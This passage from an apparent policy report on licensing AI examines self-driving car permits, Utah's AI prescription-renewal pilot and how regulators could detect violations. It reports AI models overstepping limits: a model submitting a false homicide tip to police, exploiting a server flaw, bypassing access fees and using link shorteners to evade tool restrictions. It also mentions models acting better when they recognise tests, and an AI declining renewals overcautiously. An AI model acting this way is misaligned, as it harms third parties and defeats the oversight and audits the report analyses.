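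Engineering is therefore the better explanation for Waymo's record. But this is weak evidence against permits, because a careful company would probably test thoroughly under any rules. Permits would help most by stopping careless companies, and crash data don't include cars that never reached the road. To measure that effect, researchers would need records from several companies under each kind of rule. Texas has since passed a law requiring state authorization, which may eventually allow a comparison of the years before and after, although with so few companies, one new arrival could change the result more than the law did.

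### What 50,000 miles can show

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They used the figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three from Section 3, which divides three by the number of trials without a failure, the cars would need

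3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that their death rate was no higher than ours. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take twelve and a half years. The same fleet would finish California's 50,000 miles in 20 hours.

After 50,000 miles without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 5,500 times the human average. A car 100 times as deadly as the average driver would complete that distance without killing anyone about 95% of the time. For a heavy truck that completes 500,000 miles without a death, the upper limit is still about 550 times the average for all vehicles.

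Crashes are more common than deaths, so a short test gives more information about them, but not much more. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers. Compared with that rate, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a driverless car crashes at most about 32 times as often as human drivers do.

The mileage requirement makes more sense as a way to find frequent faults. If a fault appears at random once every *m* miles on average, the chance that it appears at least once in a test of *d* miles is 1 − *e*<sup>−*d*/*m*</sup>.

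| Average distance between appearances of a fault | Chance of seeing it in 50,000 miles | Chance of seeing it in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 miles | 39% | 99% |
| 1 million miles | 5% | 39% |
| 100 million miles | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If a car mishandles a particular kind of roadwork once every 10,000 miles, the fault will almost certainly appear while a safety driver is there to brake. This is a real benefit, and it costs a serious company little. The first two stages can't do much to catch a fault that appears once in a million miles, although a fleet the size of Waymo's would encounter it dozens of times.

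Mileage is also a crude measure of readiness. A car meets more pedestrians in one mile of downtown San Francisco than in many miles of desert highway, so two companies could drive the same distance and learn very different amounts. Counting specific situations, such as left turns across traffic at dusk, would be a better measure.

Most of the evidence that a car is safe enough to deploy therefore has to come from the safety case, which includes simulations, component tests and analysis of what could go wrong. Reports of hard braking and system failures can add to this evidence because these events happen often enough to count. The reports help only if such events predict serious crashes, and the department will need several years of data from companies with different records to find out whether they do.

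### Utah's permission to renew prescriptions

Utah's program involves Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the program the first state-approved one in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

The patient proves their identity, uploads a photograph of the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. Doctronic checks a national database for a more recent prescription. The AI then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4 and notes that a one-minute renewal could greatly help someone with no car or no doctor nearby.

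Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, limits the AI to renewing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes vitamin D, antidepressants and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The AI may not start a treatment or change a dose. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, which leaves about 190 drugs.

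Utah's agreement lets one named product do one defined task that would otherwise be unlawful, so it is a deployment license in the sense used here, although Utah avoids calling it one. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that an agreement gives a company no license or property right and that the office can end it at any time for any reason. Eric Bressman, whose plan for licensing clinical AI appeared in Section 3, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that is not human, "whether or not we want to call it that" (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

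Professional responsibility for a renewal is less clear. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the office says that physicians' usual licensing standards still apply. But in the agreement as signed, the state promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber. A patient can still sue Doctronic, which must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. A named physician who never sees the case has much less to lose, so the name on the prescription offers less protection than patients might think.

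### How the stages work

The agreement describes three stages of review.

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterward.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes less physician review than the signed text does, with physicians checking only 10% of cases in the second stage and a random sample in the third. The signed text is more reliable, and the difference is large, because a 10% sample of 1,000 patients would leave 900 unreviewed.

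The 250-prescription threshold originally counted all drugs together. The state has since changed it, so each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The correction is important because, under the original rule, 250 renewals of vitamins and allergy pills could have moved blood thinners to the second stage, although a missed drug interaction is far more dangerous with a blood thinner.

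The new rule could also make the first stage very long. The drug list sorts medicines into nine classes, and if the state uses these as its groups, they would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions in total. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that the radio station KUER published in October 2026, reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed requests count, Doctronic would need almost three years at that pace, about the maximum length of a pilot. Common drugs would move ahead much sooner, and some groups might never advance.

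The agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for any of them. It also doesn't restart the count when Doctronic changes its software.

### The first five months

According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the physician who reviewed the recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other decisions overly cautious.

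At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of them, and the second would accept about 43 of the remaining 65. That leaves about 22 that neither physician would approve without more information. If the AI sent the other 280 requests to a physician, about 87 of those referrals would be unnecessary. The system seems to err mostly toward caution, which is inconvenient for patients but safer than renewing too readily.

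The 97% figure is inflated because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and could approve them, while nobody rechecked the 655 that the first had accepted. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, but the 91% figure is closer to what most people would understand by "agreement".

All the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, so even honest reviewers had reason to want the pilot to succeed. They may also have shared habits that outside doctors would question. The published rates don't show whether the physicians would have made the same decisions without first seeing the AI's.

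Some of the state's own findings are reassuring. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because doctors often disagree about routine cases. The state has also begun an independent evaluation, whose results should carry more weight than these figures.

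The AI completed at most about a quarter of requests, well below the 72% it recommended for renewal. The two figures probably have different denominators, since a patient may fail the identity check or ask for a drug that isn't on the list. If so, the 91% applies to patients who passed these filters, and the state still has little evidence on whether the service improves access for everyone else.

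### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a refill is more than a clerical task because it gives a doctor the chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or replace a drug that no longer suits the patient.

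The state refused the next day. Two officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was only advisory. They also suggested that the members should have raised the matter at a public meeting rather than in a private letter.

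This was a good answer to whether patients were in danger in April, but a weaker one to the board's main concern, because the first stage is meant to lead to a later one in which no physician sees most renewals. ABC News reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that its executives would not say whether they had asked the US Food and Drug Administration for permission. The state's approval may therefore not settle whether the service is legal.

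The clinical objection is hard to test with the data Utah collects. A physician who reads the AI's interview can judge whether a renewal looks reasonable, but a patient who stays on an outdated drug for another year may never be recorded as an error. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be more thorough than what they replace. A fair test would compare the health of Doctronic's patients after a year or two with that of similar patients who renewed in the usual way, preferably with random assignment. The board's members also have a professional interest in who may prescribe, though this doesn't make their medical argument wrong.

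The objection didn't stop the pilot, but it changed the process. According to the Utah Medical Board's June 18 minutes (2026), members discussed forming a working group with the AI office. One member, James Sutton, complained that the original focus had been "how do we do this" rather than whether to do it at all. The group now meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval.

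### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%,

or one renewal in 83. If Doctronic later handled 100,000 renewals a year at that rate, 1,200 of them would contain a serious error. The actual rate could also be zero, and 250 cases can't distinguish between these possibilities. If the second stage also passed without a serious error, the limit after 1,250 cases would fall to 0.24%, or 240 errors a year.

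These limits assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, 250 cases would provide only as much evidence as about 125, and the limit would double to 2.4%. Reviewers could easily miss an error caused by information missing from the AI's interview, such as a supplement the patient forgot to mention.

They also assume that the cases resemble later ones. When the 250 cases were a total across all 192 drugs, there was little more than one case per drug. Requiring 250 cases per class would raise the average to about a dozen per drug, still too few to rule out an error rate above 20% for any one drug considered alone. Much of the evidence can carry over between similar drugs, since the AI asks similar questions about two blood pressure pills. It carries over less well to the one drug in a class that needs a special blood test.

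Changes to the software weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since physicians had found it overly cautious. That would help patients the AI had turned away for no good reason. But a less cautious system will probably also approve more renewals that it shouldn't, and no one can tell how many from the first 250 cases.

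A trial of 250 cases tests an AI's ordinary judgment fairly well but is a very poor test for rare disasters. Suppose the state passed an AI only if physicians agreed with it in at least 95% of the cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 96% of the time, while one with a true rate of 93% would pass about 10% of the time.

Utah could use simulated patients to test for rare dangers, an option California lacks on public roads. An examiner could send the renewal system thousands of simulated requests overnight, including dangerous drug combinations that a real clinic might see once a year, without risk to anyone. The supervised stages would still be needed to show how the system handles the way real patients describe their symptoms.

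### What a 10% sample catches

In the third stage, physicians would see at most one renewal in ten, and so on average at most a tenth of the errors. If a month's renewals contain *k* serious errors, the chance that a 10% sample includes none of them is about 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, which is high when *k* is small.

| Serious errors among all renewals | Chance that a 5% sample contains none | Chance that a 10% sample contains none |
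|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 29 | 23% | 5% |

The system would have to make 29 serious errors before a 10% sample was 95% likely to include at least one. With a 5% sample, which the agreement also allows, that number rises to 59.

Low volume makes this worse. The AI completed fewer than 67 requests a month in the first nine months, so a 10% sample would be at most six or seven a month. If 1.2% of renewals contained a serious error, the sample would include about one error a year. Physicians would need to recognize that error after months of reading renewals that were nearly all fine.

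The state could make better use of the same number of reviews by concentrating them on the riskiest drugs. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month, and 80 are for blood thinners and other drugs where a mistake could kill. An even 10% sample would include about eight of these. Physicians could review all 80, plus 20 of the others chosen at random, and still read only 100 cases. They would be slower to notice problems with lower-risk prescriptions such as vitamin D. The same logic favors extra reviews just after a software update.

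Pharmacists and patients provide another check, because either can ask for a physician to review a renewal. They will catch some errors that the sample misses, especially a wrong dose or an interaction that the pharmacy's software flags. The agreement uses the rate of these requests as a performance measure from the second stage on. A rising rate would be a useful warning, as long as Doctronic doesn't make the option harder to find.

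### The later pilots

Utah has approved more pilots while the first is still producing evidence. Legion Health and August AI, like Doctronic, only renew existing prescriptions. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported three approvals in October that could eventually lead to care plans and drugs without human review. Among the newer companies, Nolla Health can write first-time prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and Expect Fitness offers symptom checks and physical therapy exercises.

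Writing a first prescription requires a diagnosis, so it is harder than renewing one. The state has partly compensated by choosing a condition where mistakes do less damage. Nolla may prescribe only creams and similar treatments for the skin, and must turn away minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

Nolla's stages are also stricter than Doctronic's. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (cases the system must refuse) across hundreds of cases. Physicians then review its work every week, and in the last stage they check at least 10% each month. A severe injury or critical failure sends the system back to full review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

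Setting a passing score is a clear improvement on Doctronic's agreement, but whether Nolla passes will depend on how it counts agreement between the AI and physicians. Doctronic scored 91% by its first reviewer's judgment, which would have failed a 95% test. It scored 97% when a case counted as agreement if either of two physicians approved, which would have passed. The state should therefore specify the counting method before the first case arrives, along with who pays the reviewers and whether they see the AI's answer first.

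Officials told the medical board that they had about 40 more proposals to evaluate. They are also considering several long-term models. One would train an AI under federal evaluation, give it a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and then discipline it much as the state disciplines physicians. This model closely resembles the plan by Bressman and colleagues. With 40 pilots, the state could also try different probation lengths and sampling rates on similar products and learn which reveal errors soonest.

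## How violations would be found

Checking a sample of prescriptions, as Utah does, can reveal mistakes by a company that obeys its license. An authority also has to find companies that break the rules. A company may operate without a license. A license holder may exceed the license's scope, for example by letting an agent send money to strangers when it only has permission to pay familiar companies. A license holder may also give the authority false or incomplete information about what its agent did.

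An unlicensed company has filed nothing, so the authority has to find it through other sources. A license holder that exceeds the scope of its license usually leaves evidence in its own records, but someone has to read them to find it. If a license holder misreports, those records are unreliable, so the authority needs a second source to check them against.

### When breaking the rules pays

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

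*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that the authority catches and punishes a violation, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the company gains by the violation. The table uses invented numbers.

| Violation | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup skips a $200,000 license application | $200,000 | 2% | $10 million |
| A budgeting service lets its agent pay strangers, to earn more fees | $1 million | 50% | $2 million |
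| The service hides a fault to avoid a suspension | $5 million | 10% | $50 million |

Larger penalties can make up for poor detection only if the violator has enough to lose. A startup with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, so a 2% chance of detection costs it an expected $20,000, a tenth of what it saves. To deter such startups, the authority would have to catch more than one in five. Revocation threatens only companies that have a license, and it may not deter them either. If the budgeting service expects to earn $20 million from its license, a 10% chance of losing the license costs it an expected $2 million, less than the $5 million it gains by hiding the fault.

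### Why most teenagers obey

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) is hard for police to enforce because an officer usually can't tell from another car whether a driver is 17 or 21. New Jersey fines a teenager $100 for breaking a GDL restriction. If driving two friends home is worth $5 to the teenager, the fine deters the trip only if police catch more than one in 20, and they almost certainly catch far fewer.

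Teenagers mostly obey the limits anyway. Curry, Pfeiffer and Elliott (2017) estimated that New Jersey drivers with intermediate licenses broke the passenger limit on about 8% of trips and the night limit on about 3%. Their rough sample of who was on the road was drivers in crashes that someone else had caused, so the estimate doesn't depend on teenagers' honesty. Becker's condition leaves out most of the likely reasons teenagers obey, such as parents who control the car keys.

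In May 2010 New Jersey made enforcement easier by requiring drivers under 21 with a learner's permit or an intermediate license to put reflective decals on their license plates. Curry and others (2013) found that citations for GDL violations rose by 14% in the first year and that crashes among intermediate drivers fell by 9%. In a two-year follow-up, Curry and others (2015) estimated the reduction at about 9.5%, or roughly 3,200 crashes.

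A 14% increase in a small number of citations seems too little to explain such a large drop in crashes. Teenagers may have overestimated their chance of being caught, or parents may have become stricter when the neighbors could see the decal. The researchers studied one state and relied on adjustments for trends among slightly older drivers, so something else may have made young drivers safer at the same time. The decal is still the best evidence from human licensing that making a license visible can improve compliance.

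### Boards that wait for complaints

Occupational boards mostly learn of violations from complaints. The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth attended licensing board meetings in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025) and found that boards energetically pursued people who worked without a license but were often lenient with license holders who had harmed their customers.

Complaints themselves explain part of this difference. A licensed electrician who loses work to an unlicensed one has both a reason to complain and the knowledge to do it. A patient who received poor treatment may not know it. Suppose 30% of harmed patients realize what happened, 10% of those complain and the board acts on 20% of the complaints. The chance that a physician faces discipline for harming a patient is then

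30% × 10% × 20% = 0.6%.

An AI licensing authority that relied on complaints would probably miss the same kinds of violations. Companies with licensed bill-paying agents would quickly report an unlicensed rival, but nobody would report an agent that overpaid each household's bills by $3 a month, because no household would notice.

### Driverless cars in public view

Driverless cars are easier to police because witnesses can see them break traffic laws. Until this year, California police who saw a violation had no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also demand information about risky driving or about vehicles operating without a permit, which helps it find both unlicensed operation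 and operation outside a permit's scope. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven listed changes, including changes to the vehicle's level of automation and the days on which it operates. An observer may not be able to tell that a car's level of automation has changed, though a car driving on the wrong day is easy to spot.

The DMV used its power to narrow a permit in November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. A motorist also filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction area, but the DMV said the company's cars had repeatedly entered such zones despite earlier corrections. Starting November 11, it barred them from freeways until Waymo could show that they handle construction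 and emergency scenes safely. Waymo planned to keep testing there with a specialist in the car, which in effect returns freeway driving to the first of California's stages.

The most serious case so far involved misreporting. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed its officials the next day ended at the first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

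Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video. But more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, and those who attended didn't mention it. Cruise later paid federal fines of $1.5 million and $500,000 over incomplete and false reports. General Motors was spending more than $1 billion a year on Cruise, so losing the permits was a much larger penalty than the fines. The DMV might not have discovered the omission if Cruise had been its only source of information. An authority is more likely to catch misreporting if two agencies receive reports of the same event and compare them.

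### Tools for AI agents

Most of what an AI agent does happens out of public view, so an authority would need ways to find violations that don't depend on eyewitnesses. The table lists the main options.

| Tool | No license | Beyond the license's scope | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Yes, if others turn away agents without one | Yes, if linked to the license's terms | No |
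| Tamper-resistant logs | No | Yes, if somebody reads them | Catch later changes but not omissions |
| Audits | No | Yes | Yes, with outside records |
| Incident reports | Rarely | Only what the company notices | Only when compared with other reports |
| Checks by banks and websites | Yes, for actions that pass through them | Yes | Yes, as a second record |
| Chip-level licensing | Yes, for large training runs | Partly | Yes, for computing power and location |

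An agent identifier works like New Jersey's decal. When the bill-paying agent contacts a bank, it would present a number that the bank can look up. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorization to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper therefore proposes a registry that ties each agent to a person or company. For licensing, the entry would also need to list the agent's scope, since a bank that knows only the agent's name can't tell whether a $5,000 payment is allowed.

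Copying a number is easy, so the agent would have to prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. Even then, an identifier helps only against agents that present one. Some parents in New Jersey opposed the decals because they feared strangers would target their children. Companies may similarly worry that a shop that recognizes their agent could block it or raise the price, which gives them a reason to disguise it as a human customer.

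In a tamper-resistant log, each entry includes a short code, called a hash, calculated from the previous entry. If the company later changes an old payment, every later code stops matching. The company would send the latest code to the authority each day, so it couldn't recalculate the codes to hide the change. This prevents a company from altering old records after a complaint, but it doesn't reveal a payment that the company never logged.

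### The false murder tip

Even a complete log is of little use until someone reads it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a police page with a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description.

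The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable".

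This happened in an internal test, so a deployment license would not have covered it. But it shows that a capable company can take more than two months to notice what its own model did. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery, common in incident reporting rules, would have shortened only the last nine days of the delay.

It is also debatable whether the model exceeded its instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions barred the model from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". If a license had used those words, the authority enforcing it would have had to argue about whether a false tip is destructive. A license that listed the forms an agent may submit would settle the matter, and software could check compliance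 automatically.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data without the required fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Fortune reports that Anthropic describes most of this as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete its task. These cases qualify the point in Section 3 that limits on access are safer than instructions. The agent may find gaps in a limit built into its own tools, but the bank's own limits don't depend on the agent's software.

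### Looking through the logs

Anthropic's search for earlier incidents gives an idea of how much there is to read. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for such cases (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). At one transcript a minute, reading them all would take about eight million hours, or a year's work for 4,000 full-time readers. Software therefore has to do the first pass, and if it wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000, people would still have 48,000 harmless ones to read.

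Searches also tend to find what people thought to look for. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the review that found most of the October cases began in July with cybersecurity tests, where internet access was supposed to be off. Anthropic looked for severe incidents first and only later for milder ones, such as the false tip. The review was still going on when the company published its report.

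Rijo also notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or how often the behavior occurred. Without these figures, a licensing authority couldn't tell a rare fault from a common one. A license should therefore require the company to report how much it searched as well as what it found.

Anthropic makes the model and had its own logs. A license holder that rents a model may have fewer logs to search and may not know which agents its employees use. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, people in most organizations already use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. So a bank could be careful with its licensed agent while an employee uses an unlicensed one to answer customers.

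### Paying companies to confess

A penalty can't deter a violation that the company doesn't know about. It can give the company a reason to search for violations, but only if searching doesn't leave the company worse off. If the authority imposes the full penalty for every violation a company reports, the company does better by not looking.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes the usual remedy, a lower penalty for those who report themselves. A company that discovers its own violation will report it if the lower penalty is less than *p* × *F*, the chance of detection times the full penalty. If the full penalty is $5 million and the reduced one is $100,000, a company with a 5% chance of being caught would pay $250,000 on average by staying silent, so it reports. With a 1% chance, it would pay only $50,000 on average, so it stays silent.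 Voluntary reporting therefore depends on the authority having some other way to detect violations.

The authority could also require license holders to search for violations, for example by scanning each day's log within a week. An inspector could test this by posing as a customer and asking the agent to do something outside its scope. If the agent did it, the inspector would time how long the company took to report it.

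### Audits, and models that recognize them

An auditor can catch misreporting by comparing the company's log with records that the company doesn't control. Suppose the budgeting service leaves 100 embarrassing payments out of a log of 100,000. If an auditor picks 1,000 payments at random from the banks' records and looks for each in the log, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

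With 3,000 payments it is about 95%. If the banks agreed to share the records, software could compare all 100,000 overnight and would find every omission.

Audits can find violations long after they begin. An annual audit might find in December that a February update had let an agent pay strangers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to monitor agents or to intervene when necessary. The European system they examine also divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which can slow a response further.

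Testing the agent instead of reading its records raises a further problem, because AI models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better than they would in ordinary use. The auditor would then overestimate how well the agent keeps to its scope, even if the company was honest.

Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect the laboratory emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An auditor of AI agents can similarly take evidence from real cases, which involve customers' actual bills and real consequences, and compare the error rate in use with the error rate in tests. A large gap is a reason to distrust the tests. This works for common mistakes, but a rare and dangerous action may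 never occur in the sample, so the auditor has to rely on tests for the behavior where a misleading result would matter most.

### Checks by whoever receives the request

A bank that receives a payment request is well placed to detect unlicensed agents and breaches of scope, because it sees the request before the money moves. Schwab has repeatedly blocked Meta's agent (Section 1), which shows that large firms can already recognize at least some agents. A bank could refuse payments outside an agent's scope and report each refusal to the authority. If banks reported ten thousand refusals in one week, all from the same version of an agent, the authority would learn of a fault much faster than it would from complaints.

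The report to the authority is the important part. In Philadelphia the spam filter kept the false tip from investigators, but the police didn't learn that a machine had sent it until Anthropic told them more than two months later. According to Rijo, the operator of a link-shortening service that Claude had used did contact Anthropic directly. But a small website has no obvious place to send such a complaint unless the agent carries an identifier.

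These checks have two main gaps. An agent that logs in with the customer's password and uses an ordinary browser may look just like the customer. Some actions, such as giving bad medical advice to a patient at home, have no recipient with a reason to check them. Banks also have competing products, so a bank might falsely claim that a rival's agent had exceeded its license. The agent's operator would need access to the record of each refusal and a way to challenge the refusal.

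### Licensing the chips

Training a powerful model takes thousands of specialized chips, which makes unlicensed developers easier to find than unlicensed agents. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes chips that would operate only while they held a valid cryptographic license. If an authority let the license expire, the chips would stop working without anyone having to find them. Other mechanisms could confirm how much computing power a training run used and catch developers that underreported it.

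Chips could also help prove their location. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and receives the reply within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server. O'Gara and colleagues think location checks could help enforce export controls, since there is evidence that chips have been diverted on a large scale to countries that aren't supposed to have them.

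These rules would affect few other computers, because high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. But the chips would have to resist tampering by skilled attackers, possibly including governments, which O'Gara and colleagues consider an open problem. Manufacturers would also need years to design and sell them, and older chips would remain in use. Owners might reasonably worry that a government could use the same mechanism to spy on them or shut down a lawful business.

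Chip licensing would do little to reveal unlicensed deployments. A chip can measure how much computation it performs more easily than it can identify what the computation is for, and an agent that handles one household's bills needs very little computing power.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the largest source of unlicensed supply. The restricted-access programs in Section 3 don't work for them, and anyone with suitable hardware can run one without an identifier or a log.

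The value of a license for finding security holes depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag were six months, for example, people could get a similar ability without a license about six months after each advance. That is much less than the few years Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing could achieve at most, though defenders could still use the time to repair their software.

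The delay could grow if licensing covered the release of open weights, but some of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American or European authority couldn't easily punish them. Within a country, the authority could require a license from companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, because these companies have addresses, bank accounts and something to lose. It would be much less likely to find a criminal who runs a model on private machines. That person is already breaking more serious laws, so a penalty for having no license would add little deterrence.

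Most people who run an open-weight agent will have harmless purposes. A household might download one to pay its bills and give it the bank password without telling anyone. The authority would almost never find out, so by Becker's condition no reasonable fine would deter the household. Since the losses would fall mainly on the people who chose the agent, the authority would do better to leave them alone and spend its money inspecting services with a million customers.

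## Where regulatory capture would show

An authority that can find violations may still decline to punish them, or may write rules that suit the companies and professions it oversees. Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the interests of a regulated or competing group instead of the public's. It is hard to prove because a rule that enriches a group usually has a respectable public purpose too. Clinical AI is a good place to look for it because AI companies and physicians both have money at stake in who gets a license.

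### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes or fixing prices. Occupational licensing was one of his main examples.

The public tolerates regulatory capture because each person loses little. Suppose three million households subscribe to bill-paying agents, and a needlessly hard licensing test keeps out cheaper newcomers and adds $2 a year to each subscription. Together, the households lose $6 million a year. If five companies split that equally, each gains $1.2 million, which is easily enough to pay for a lobbyist, while hardly any subscriber would spend an afternoon studying the test to save $2.

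Stigler's theory explains the motive for capture, but a motive is weak evidence because almost any rule benefits someone in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must give a defensible account of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it, toward what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

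Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. Abolishing a licensing board makes sense if capture is strong, but if it is weak, replacing some of the members or narrowing the board's powers would be better.

Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. These are opinions about how influence works, so they would not satisfy Carpenter and Moss, but they suggest that an investigator should look for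 missing rules as well as barriers to entry.

### Boards run by their own professions

Occupational licensing creates an opportunity for capture because many board members decide who may compete with them. Rebecca Haw Allensworth counted about 1,790 state licensing boards for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). In about 85% of them, the law requires a majority of members to be active in the profession the board regulates. There is a good reason for this requirement, since judging whether a surgeon was careless takes medical expertise.

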